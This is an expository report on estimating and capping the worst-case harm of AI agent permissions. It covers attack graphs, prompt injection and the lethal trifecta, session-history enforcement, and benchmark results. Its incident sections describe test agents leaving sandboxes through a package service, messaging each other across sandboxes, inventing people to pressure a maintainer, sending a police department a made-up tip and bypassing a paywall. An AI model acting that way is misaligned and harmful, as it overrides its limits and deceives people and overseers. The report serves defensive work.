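*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) scores each action by its residual loss, which is the loss that remains after the organisation has recovered what it can. Nobody knows in advance how much the organisation will recover, so the score is a high quantile of the possible residual losses. The 95% quantile, for example, is the amount that the loss will not exceed in 95% of cases, known in finance as the value-at-risk at the 95% level.

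Mohammadi simulates a company whose purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000. An order of value v leaves a residual loss of v × (1 − r), where r is the fraction the company recovers. The simulation draws r from a Beta(6, 2) distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1, is concentrated at high values and averages 0.75. The average loss is therefore 0.25v, and the value-at-risk is 0.52v.

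Value-at-risk marks where the worst 5% of cases begin, but says nothing about how bad they are. Expected shortfall measures this by averaging the losses in those cases. For Mohammadi's distribution it comes to about 0.60v. A $50,000 order then has four different prices:

| Measure | Share of order value | Loss on a $50,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.25 | $12,500 |
| Value-at-risk, 95% | 0.52 | $26,000 |
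| Expected shortfall, 95% | 0.60 | $30,000 |
| Largest possible loss | 1.00 | $50,000 |

Here value-at-risk and expected shortfall are close because the company can't lose more than the price of the order. They can differ greatly when rare losses are enormous. Suppose two permissions each cause a loss of $1,000 in 96% of cases. In the other 4%, one causes a loss of $50,000 and the other $5 million. Both have a value-at-risk of $1,000, but their expected shortfalls are about $40,000 and $4 million.

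Value-at-risk can also mislead when an agent uses a permission more than once. If one use has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing, its value-at-risk is zero. Two independent uses have a 7.8% chance of at least one such loss, so their combined value-at-risk is $1 million, although adding the separate figures gives zero. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because the figure for combined uses never exceeds the sum of their separate figures. Mohammadi acknowledges this advantage and says the method doesn't depend on value-at-risk, which the paper uses because operators know it and simulating it takes little computation.

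Quantiles and expected shortfall both depend on probabilities that an adversary can change, so neither gives the worst case for an untrusted agent. In the purchasing example, the usual recovery rate of 75% reflects dealings with ordinary suppliers. An adversary could place the order with an accomplice who returns nothing, and the loss would be the full $50,000. The deployer should compare that figure with the cap on worst-case loss. The quantiles are better suited to planning for honest mistakes and deciding how much money to reserve for them.

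Some harms are also hard to express in dollars. Mohammadi allows the estimate to be a list of separate amounts when money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure have no common unit. That seems more honest than inventing a dollar value for the witness's address. A deployer would then need a separate limit for each entry, and some of those limits may have to be zero.

### A more skilled adversary

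The true worst case of a permission doesn't depend on who uses it, but people's estimates often do, because they picture a particular attacker. The billing-email permission gives very different results under different assumptions, again with invented figures:

| Assumed adversary | Messages sent | Customers who pay | Money returned | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 200 | 4 | Half | $3,000 |
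| Skilled | 2,000 | 200 | None | $300,000 |
| Worst case | 2,000 | 2,000 | None | $3,000,000 |

A clumsy attacker writes an unconvincing message, and a customer complains within an hour. A skilled attacker writes one that fools a tenth of the customers and goes unnoticed for ten hours, then moves the money before any bank can return it. A deployer who caps acceptable harm at $10,000 would grant the permission if they pictured the clumsy attacker, even though the skilled one could do more harm than the cap allows.

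The $3 million estimate assumes that every customer would pay, because the deployer has no reliable way to choose a lower success rate, especially as models become more persuasive. The actual loss would very probably be smaller. Limits in the mail server, such as the cap of 20 messages a day, are a better way to reduce the estimate, because they work however convincing the messages are.

Anthropic's incident-response agent shows how a better model can make an estimate of harm out of date. According to Clinton, the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause before any person arrived. It then used Slack to ask another internal agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

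Clinton's team had not originally listed this outcome. With the second agent involved, Clinton thinks the worst outcome is a code change that contains a line from the production logs, which is still mild. But the older model already had access to Slack, so the route to the other agent was probably open all along, and the estimate was already too low before the upgrade. Clinton advises basing limits on more than what today's model seems able to do.

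### Expert agreement and real incidents

Very little published work tests estimates of this kind. No study appears to have asked several experts to rate the same agent permissions independently for worst-case harm, or compared such ratings with losses in later incidents. *Bounded Agents* recommends setting the approval weights from experts' rankings or an organisation's incident records, but its resource scores are only illustrations. Mohammadi constructed the loss distribution for a simulation rather than deriving it from real purchases.

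Waghmare and Sufi come closest to a test of expert agreement. Sufi reviewed a sample of their draft classifications, and of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. This is weak evidence about how well experts agree, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. The disagreements still show some reasons why estimates differ, such as whether an outsider might see a change and who could reverse it.

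Agreement is better when people or models grade actions that have already happened. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses a seven-level scale that rises from no harm, through reversible and irreversible effects on the user, to effects on other people and expanded privileges. The top level is for a chain of increasingly harmful actions. Three AI models graded 188 recorded runs, and their agreement was 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But all three rated every escalating chain two levels too low. The models also had a written scale and a record of what the agent did, whereas someone choosing permissions has to imagine what it might do.

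Human experts can agree on whether an action is harmful. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), experts who marked the harmful tool calls in a set of workflows had an agreement score of 0.82. Agreeing on how harmful something is may be much harder. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated responses from mental-health chatbots, and only about 19% of the variation in their severity ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement and error. Some of the disagreement was about what an AI system should be doing, so clearer instructions might not have removed it.

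The result for ratings of chatbot responses may not hold for ratings of permissions, but it is a reason to get more than one estimate. If several people separately estimate the harm from the same permission, the deployer should investigate the highest figure before averaging, because whoever gave it may have thought of an outcome the others missed.

Software security has a longer record of comparing risk scores with actual attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a given software flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 1,226 flaws that attackers were known to have used and found that 275 (22.4%) had no EPSS score beforehand. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that only 19.9% of flaws that attackers later used had ever scored above 0.5. If forecasts are this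 unreliable for ordinary software, which has large databases of past attacks, a deployer has little basis for assuming that an agent's permission is unlikely to be misused.

Severity scores have problems too. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how serious a flaw is. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed people who assign these ratings and found that 85% considered the system inconsistent, although 80% found it useful.

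## What an agent can reach beyond its written permissions

An estimate of harm starts from the agent's list of permissions, which usually leaves out part of what the agent can do. The computer it runs on may hold other credentials, other programs may act on what it writes, and the software meant to confine it may have flaws. The estimate has to cover all of this because an adversary choosing the agent's actions would use whatever works.

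### Where the extra authority comes from

Parkinson and colleagues point out that the system issuing an agent's credentials can count only the authority it has issued. Anything else the agent can reach is easy to overlook because nobody decided to grant it.

An agent's access beyond its written permissions often comes from a credential that someone left where the agent can read it. Developers keep passwords in configuration files, and browsers stay signed in to their owners' accounts. An agent installed on a personal computer may get all of these at once. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents such as OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines and which run with the full privileges of whoever starts them. The owner may only want the agent to sort one folder, but it can also use the command line, the browser and any saved passwords.

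A credential that someone grants on purpose can cover too much, like the GitHub token that gives the coding assistant access to all 50 repositories. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack.

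Tools may also have access rights of their own. Suppose a company connects an agent to a search tool that signs in to the company's files as an administrator. The agent's written permission is "search", but the results can include salary records that the person using the agent isn't allowed to open.

Some programs act on an agent's work without a request from it. A build server runs the code in a repository, and a scheduled job may process every file in a folder. An agent that can write to the repository or the folder can influence what those programs do with their own credentials, much as Tymshare's customer did with the compiler. Other agents can extend its reach in the same way.

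An agent can also get past its written permissions through people, by asking an administrator for wider access or a colleague to run a command. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't show that users would approve harmful ones. But if the person approving an action knows only what the agent has told them, anyone estimating the worst case should assume they will approve it.

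Finally, the boundary may be faulty. A firewall rule may contain a typo, or a program may check a permission too late. Zhang and colleagues describe an add-on whose setup code runs before the permission check. A deployer can find and list stray credentials and helpful services, but the list will leave out any undiscovered faults.

### Whether a right can ever be acquired

In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed that no general method exists for working out what rights a program could eventually acquire. Their paper, *Protection in Operating Systems*, represents a computer system as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might act on, such as a file, and each cell lists the row's rights over the column. A fixed set of commands can change the table, including by creating and deleting programs and files. For example, one command might let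 a program that owns a file give another program the right to read it.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman then asked whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting table, could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. They proved that this question is undecidable, so no procedure can answer it correctly for every system.

The proof shows that the table can work as a computer by using it to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Each square has its own row in the table, rights represent the symbols, and a command carries out each of the machine's instructions. One special right appears only if the machine stops. A procedure that could answer every question about rights could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which is impossible, and Shi and colleagues' proof relies on the same impossibility.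 Unlike their theorem, the 1976 result concerns the permission system, so it holds however the agent is inclined to behave.

The result doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular company's permissions. The difficulty depends on commands being able to create new programs and files without limit. If they can't, the table has a fixed size. With three programs, four files and two rights, there are 24 places where a right can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁴ possible tables, or about 16.8 million. A computer can check them all, but each additional file multiplies the number by 64, so checking every table soon becomes impractical.

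The calculation is much faster if programs also never lose a right they have gained. Every command that changes anything then fills at least one of the 24 places, so nothing can change after 24 additions. Harrison and Ruzzo later showed that the question can remain undecidable if programs can still create things, even without deletion.

Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder's *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977) limits programs to four kinds of command, with which they can take rights from one another, grant them, create new objects and give rights up. It presents a method for deciding whether one program can gain a given right over another, and the method's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

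Real systems rarely fit these restricted models exactly, but a deployer can choose a model that allows at least as much as the real system does. For example, the model could treat all the files that could ever exist in a folder as one object and assume that no right is ever lost. If the agent can't reach the customer database in the model, it can't reach it in reality either, provided the model includes every relevant connection. A path to the database in the model may not exist in the real system, so the deployer needs to check any that turn up.

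### A three-step example

Attack graphs apply this approach to computer networks. An attack graph starts with what an attacker can already do and adds rules for which abilities and conditions together produce a new ability. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) assumes that an attacker never has to give up one ability to gain another. A program can then apply the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new, without examining every possible order of attack.

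Suppose the programmer gives the coding assistant permission to write code in public repository A so that it can fix the failing build. The programmer also writes down how the surrounding systems are connected. A build server runs whatever code is in A. The server stores a token that can read all the private repositories, one of which contains the password for a customer database. The database accepts connections from the build server.

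| Step | What the assistant can already do | Fact about its surroundings | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write code in A | The build server runs A's code | Run commands on the build server |
| 2 | Run commands on the build server | The server stores a token for the private repositories | Read the private repositories |
| 3 | Run commands on the build server and read the private repositories | One repository contains the database password, and the database accepts the server's connections | Read and delete customer records |

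The calculation stops there because no recorded fact allows a fourth step. The earlier invented figure for the worst loss from writing code in A was $400,000. If losing the customer records would cost $6 million, L(S) is at least $6 million, even though no database appears in the assistant's written permissions.

The graph also shows how to reduce the possible loss. If the programmer replaces the build server's token with one that covers only A, the chain ends after the first step. Changing the password and keeping the new one out of the repository would protect the database, but the assistant could still read the 48 private repositories. Neither change removes a permission that the assistant needs for its work.

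An attack graph includes only recorded facts, so it can miss a fault nobody knows about. The deployer can allow for this by repeating the calculation, each time assuming that an adversary controls a different component. If control of the mail server alone would let the adversary reach the customer records, the deployer has found a weak point without knowing what fault the server might have.

### How much excess access people grant

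GitHub workflows are automated jobs that run when, for example, someone changes a project's code. *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (2022), by Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues, analysed 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% could write to the repository when they should have been limited to reading it.

The figure is so high largely because GitHub, at the time, gave workflows write permission by default, and hardly anyone changed the setting. It therefore reflects the influence of default settings more than developers' judgement. GitHub has since made read-only access the default for new organisations and personal repositories. The study also found that 97% of the repositories ran at least one plug-in from a creator GitHub had not verified, so these jobs often ran code from strangers.

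The vendor's figure of 1% for the share of cloud permissions in use suggests a similar excess. Some unused permissions may be necessary, since a company might need to restore a backup only once in five years. But an adversary can use every permission, including those the owner has forgotten, so the share in use is a poor measure of the worst case.

Agents may also choose more powerful tools than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents tested chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases. Deployers therefore can't rely on an agent to leave excess access unused.

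Zhang and colleagues looked for another kind of excess authority by auditing the source code of OpenClaw's runtime, the software that passes instructions to the model and carries out its tool calls. They collected 446 published security advisories about flaws ranging from missing checks on files to passwords written into logs. Every part of the runtime has the agent's full privileges, so a flaw in any part can expose everything the agent can reach.

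The team used 229 of the advisories to write rules for finding similar flaws automatically and tested the rules on the other 217. CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, found 13.8% of the flaws in the test set with its standard security rules and 75.1% with the new rules. Semgrep, another such tool, found 21.7% with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new ones.

Even the better result misses about 54 of the 217 flaws, and people had already found all 217 by other means. The rules also raised many false alarms when the team tried them on current code. The audit covers only OpenClaw's advisories, so the rates may differ for other agents. An audit like this is a good way to find faults to repair, but it can't establish that none remain. It would be safer to run the agent under a separate account with few rights, so that a fault in the runtime exposes little.

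### What agents reached in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were attempting very difficult cybersecurity tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. But OpenAI had given them access to an internal service that supplied software packages, which it downloaded over its own internet connection. The agents used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

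The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the shared message board between 7 and 13 July.

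OpenAI granted permissions on the assumption that the package service would only supply packages. On that assumption, a reachability calculation would have shown no route to the internet. Treating the service as controlled by an adversary would have revealed a one-step route, along with a place where agents in different sandboxes could leave messages for one another. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed some exposed credentials. The service kept its connection, so by 8 July agents were again using it to reach the internet.

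The agents also found 14 Hugging Face user credentials on the public internet, all with write access. No inventory of OpenAI's own systems would have listed these. An agent with internet access can in effect reach whatever other people have left unprotected online, in addition to what its written permissions cover.

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in which agents did not need to escape, because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

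In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

AISI had assumed that the agents would use the internet only for their task. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. In practice, "internet access" lets an agent post on any site that accepts posts from the public and reach the people who read them, although the written permission sounds like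 it covers only reading and downloading.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search for tests with this mistake covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some with internet access. A later search of about 481 million found no other case as severe.

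Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious events. Claude ran commands on a server that had a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that in one case Claude obtained total vote counts that Georgia normally sells, but didn't reach any voter registration records. In another case, Claude sent a police department a made-up tip.

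Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the incidents minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders can't estimate how common they are. Some of the tests deliberately gave Claude internet access to see how it handled real-world tasks. This permission to browse also let it submit any form that a website offered to the public.

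Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests where the models' task was to find ways into systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do something similar. For a worst-case estimate, that frequency matters less than which routes are available to the agent. An office agent may well have the same routes as the models in these tests, such as an open internet connection or access to a service that has one.

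### What a sound boundary needs

Permission checks belong outside the model, where they can stop an action. Zhang and colleagues' audit shows that if a check runs inside the agent's own runtime with the same privileges as everything else, a fault elsewhere in the runtime may let an action bypass the check or change its rules. It is safer to run the check under a separate account or on a separate machine that the agent can't alter. Jarmak also warns that a review can record a rejection without preventing the action, unless its decision reaches an enforcement point.

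Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or leave a test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Checking before the call runs is good timing, but a classifier can make mistakes, so it should add to fixed rules instead of replacing them. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report. The company has still suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tooling is reliable. That seems sensible, since known cases are easier to block than new ones.

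The enforcement point also has to cover every route to a resource, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation in 1975. Christodorescu and colleagues analysed 11 real attacks on agents using this and other principles. In an attack that extracted data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant, they found failures of complete mediation, least privilege and control over where information flows. They warn that checking only the final tool calls can leave gaps, because agents lack the clear layers at which an operating system checks an ordinary program.

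Parkinson and colleagues consider complete coverage the most demanding assumption behind their guarantees. Their system can limit only the credentials it issues, so it can't limit a token stored inside a tool. A deployer has to look for such tokens, and for less obvious routes such as files that other programs process and messages that people act on. A deployer can also test the sandbox before each run by having a program inside it try to connect to the internet and to other internal systems, and cancel the run if any connection succeeds. This check could have caught the configuration mistake in Anthropic's tests.

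A connection test would not have been enough for OpenAI, because its agents reached the internet by misusing a service they were allowed to contact. OpenAI says that under its new network controls, compromising a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Every route out on an attack graph would then require at least two failures. This is a useful standard for other deployers, although agents in the July incident found and combined several faults.

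Refusal by default means the enforcement point blocks anything not specifically allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended this, because a mistake in a list of allowed actions usually blocks something useful and people complain, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions leaves something dangerous open and may go unnoticed until an attack. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access in its cyber tests and is building finer controls on which connections agents can make.

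The list should specify operations as well as sites. An agent that downloads tools from GitHub needs to read from it, but users can also post comments, create accounts and propose changes to other people's code there, and a rule that allows "GitHub" permits all of this. Allowing only downloads from three named repositories would still let the agent do its task, and would have blocked most of the contact with strangers that AISI describes.

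Short-lived credentials limit the damage from tokens that people forget or expose. GitHub can give apps tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. The 14 credentials that OpenAI's agents found online would probably have been useless if they had expired an hour after creation. Expiry does much less against an agent that misuses its token immediately, because copying a private repository may take only seconds. The budget on an agent's authority should address how long the agent keeps its access and how fast a deployer can withdraw it.

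Giving an agent separate identities for reading and writing prevents it from changing anything when it only needs information. The coding assistant could summarise issues under a read-only identity and switch to one that can write to A only when the programmer asks for a repair. This works only if the enforcement point decides which identity applies. If both tokens are in the assistant's environment, an adversary controlling the assistant will use the one that can write. Backups need their own identity for the same reason. In Jarmak's database case, the company would have had something to restore if the backups had required a separate credential, stored where the agent could not reach it.

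## Permissions that are dangerous together

Separate identities are useful partly because some permissions do little harm until one agent holds them together. The coding assistant poses little risk if it can read the 48 private repositories but has no way to pass the code on, or if it can comment on public issues but has seen nothing secret. With both permissions, it can publish the private code in a comment. A deployer therefore can't find the worst-case loss from a set of permissions by adding up the worst-case loss from each one.

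### Why losses do not add up

The sum can be far too low or too high, as in these three pairs with invented figures:

| Pair of permissions | Separate losses | Sum | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the private repositories; comment on issues in D | $1,000 and $500 | $1,500 | $2 million |
| Delete a customer database; delete its backups | $50,000 and $10,000 | $60,000 | $6 million |
| Two passwords, each able to delete a database that has no backup | $6 million each | $12 million | $6 million |

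If a coding assistant can read private code, the programmer might have to spend $1,000 replacing passwords that end up in its logs. Publishing the code would cost far more, but the assistant can do that only if it can also post publicly. Staff can restore a deleted database after some downtime, and they can replace deleted backups, but if an agent deletes both, they have nothing to restore from. Giving the agent a second password to the same database doesn't increase the possible loss, because it can already destroy the records with the first.

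Adding a permission can't lower L(S), so L(S) for a pair is at least the larger of the two separate losses. But the separate losses set no upper limit. Suppose a deployer with a cap of $10,000 is considering the permissions for the private repositories and the public comments. The two separate losses add up to less than the cap, yet together the permissions allow a loss 200 times the cap.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. The assistant's 40 or so tools form about 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Once a combination exceeds the cap, every larger set that contains it does too, so the deployer needs to list only the smallest dangerous sets. The deployer then makes each one a prohibited combination, meaning a set of permissions or actions that are allowed individually but must not occur together.

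A dangerous combination can arise in ordinary work. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but the email sends out salary data meant for internal use. The paper cites a study that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 real agent applications. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) also treats such combinations as a threat whether or not anyone is attacking.

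OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example that involves no secret data. An invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The company may allow both payments to that vendor and payments of that size, but by renewing, the agent also signs a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Reviewing each permission on its own would reveal nothing wrong in any of these cases.

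### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three. An attacker can then use prompt injection to steal data, by planting an instruction in the untrusted content for the model to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. This attack fails if any of the three is missing.

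People can assemble the trifecta without noticing. An email account contains private data, and it also supplies untrusted content because anyone can write to it. Any tool that makes web requests can send data out, even if it only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. The GitHub tool server had all three parts by itself, since it could read public issues and private repositories and propose changes that anyone could see. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves, but Willison points out that they can't do this for users who connect tools from several suppliers themselves.

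Filters for malicious instructions have a poor record, though they would be more convenient than giving up one of the three parts. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses a study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12, and human testers defeated all of them.

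Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, a person must approve the agent's actions or another reliable check must validate them.

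Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a malicious message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, so that the message never reaches the model. The developer could instead run the assistant in a test environment with no real private data, or let it send mail without review only to trusted recipients and require a person to check any other draft before it goes out.

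The third property in the Rule of Two is broader than the trifecta's external communication. Willison notes that the trifecta covers only data theft, while the Rule of Two also covers agents that delete, buy or alter things.

The rule still permits some dangerous pairs. Suppose the coding assistant reads public issues and writes code in the public repository A, with no access to anything private. An instruction planted in an issue could make it add malicious code that other people then install. The rule could cover this case if A counted as a sensitive system, but A's contents are already public, so its sensitivity would have to depend on the harm that writing to it allows. Judging that requires the same estimate of worst-case loss as before. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

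### When the model itself is hostile

Both rules assume the danger comes from outside the model. Untrusted input matters because it lets an attacker influence what the model does. A model already disposed to leak data can do so without any instruction if it has access to private data and an outward channel.

The assumption makes the most difference to one of Meta's own examples, an internal coding agent that can read and change an organisation's production systems. The agent satisfies the Rule of Two because the developer filters its inputs by author, so no untrusted text reaches it. The filter is a reasonable defence against prompt injection, but it doesn't remove any of the agent's permissions. It therefore doesn't lower L(S), and a hostile model could use all those permissions at once.

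For an untrusted agent, the deployer should assume that every session includes the equivalent of a malicious input. The Rule of Two then leaves room for only one of the other two properties:

| What the session combines | Rule of Two | Stricter rule for an untrusted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | Allowed | Allowed |
| Untrusted input and an outward channel | Allowed | Allowed, if misuse of the channel stays under the cap |
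| Private data and an outward channel | Allowed | Refused, unless something outside the model checks what leaves |

The condition in the middle row is necessary because a single outward permission can be disastrous. An agent that can delete backups or send payments can cause a large loss without knowing any secrets.

Tools that seem only to read must also count as outward channels. A web search sends out a query that the agent wrote, and the query could contain a password. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar observes that even a sandboxed agent can leak secrets if its work requires both the secrets and internet access. Under the stricter rule, an assistant that has read private code can answer the programmer but can't search the web, and the program that displays its answer shouldn't load images from addresses the assistant chose.

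Human approval can relax the rule if it covers every route by which the agent could send data out. OpenAI considers an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if someone approves each reply, the agent can still read the records and could disclose them through another route. The reviewer would also have to recognise a secret if the agent disguised it.

Parkinson and colleagues treat the model as potentially adversarial, but the rule in their example only forbids combining all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and an outward channel. This is enough in their example because the coding assistant can always read public issues. Every session therefore counts as having untrusted input, and the rule stops the assistant from both reading private code and writing publicly. But if the programmer removed access to the issues, the same rule would let a hostile model read private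 code and publish it. Forbidding sensitive data together with an outward channel, even without untrusted input, would close this gap.

### Checking actions against the session's history

An ordinary permission check evaluates each request separately, so it can't detect a dangerous combination. *Bounded Agents* adds a record of what the agent has already done. The enforcement point keeps this record outside the model, where the agent can't erase or change it.

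The deployer first assigns every tool to an action type, such as "read", "write" or "send externally". This makes the rules much shorter. The office workspace tested in the paper has 32 tools, which form 496 pairs, but only eight action types, which form 28. The deployer then lists the outcomes to prevent, works out the shortest sequence of actions that could produce each one, and prohibits that sequence. The workspace needed seven prohibited pairs and eight longer sequences. The other settings tested needed three to nine pairs.

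If "read" and "send externally" are a prohibited pair, an agent that has done either one can't do the other for the rest of the session. Prohibitions on three or more actions apply only when the actions happen in a particular order, even if other actions come in between. For example, the rules might let an agent read a document and share it with a colleague, but stop it from reading a document, writing the contents to a new file and then sending that file.

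Before each action, the enforcement point checks whether the action would complete a prohibited pair or sequence. If so, it refuses the action. Otherwise, the action goes ahead if it passes the other permission checks, and is recorded in the history.

The paper proves that this works if, for each outcome the deployer wants to prevent, the list of prohibited pairs includes a pair of action types that the outcome requires. No series of actions that the enforcement point allows can then produce any of those outcomes.

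If an allowed series produced one of the outcomes, it would have to include both actions from some pair in X. But the enforcement point would have refused the later action because the history already contained the earlier one, which contradicts the assumption that it allowed the whole series. The same argument covers longer sequences, because the enforcement point refuses the action that would complete one.

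The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- **The list is complete.** X must include a necessary pair for every outcome the deployer wants to prevent.
- **The enforcement point handles actions one at a time.** If it checks a read and a send together before recording either, it could allow both.
- **The list stays fixed during the session.** The user's stated task can exempt some pairs, but only before the session starts, and the model can't add exemptions.

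Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. Muruaga proposes measuring the share of listed outcomes that the rules cover. The workspace rules cover all of them, but the measure can't count an outcome that nobody thought to list. Exemptions are also risky with an untrusted agent. If the user's task requires reading a confidential report and emailing a client, exempting that pair of permissions also lets the agent email the report to the client.

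The action types have to be accurate too. *Bounded Agents* gives each tool exactly one type, which works for a tool that only sends email but not for a command line, which can read, delete and send. A deployer would have to replace the command line with narrower tools or count each use of it as every type of action it could perform.

### Tests with the attack already under way

Muruaga tested the rules on InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. Each case starts with a record in which the agent has already used a legitimate tool and read the attacker's instruction. The test then checks whether the enforcement point would block the attacker's next action. The model has no chance to refuse, so every attack succeeds when there are no rules:

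| Rules in force | Data stealing (544 cases) | Direct harm (510 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One pair missing | 39.9% | 82.0% | 60.2% |
| Complete list | 0% | 60.4% | 29.2% |

The complete list of pairs stopped all the data theft, but leaving out a single pair let about 217 of the 544 attacks through. Most of the direct harm continued even with the complete list, because those attacks needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. Stopping them would require checking the details of the action, such as who receives a payment.

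Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks, showed that the rules can fail when a tool is assigned the wrong action type. The rules stopped all 200 attacks meant to disrupt a system, but only 140 of the 200 meant to be stealthy. The other 60 used two data-export tools that the test had classified as "write" instead of "send externally", so the rule against reading and then sending didn't apply.

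The most relevant test for an untrusted agent used AgentDojo, which simulates work in an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the model had chosen to make it. There were 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack:

| Attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
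|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to the attacker | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without the rules because they depended on information the agent had not yet collected. Most of the reduction in theft came from the prohibited combinations. The improvements against destruction and manipulation came from a separate check that compares each action with the user's declared task. That check is less effective when an attack resembles the task. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate work. The other four were able to delete files because the list of prohibited combinations didn't include reading followed by deletion.

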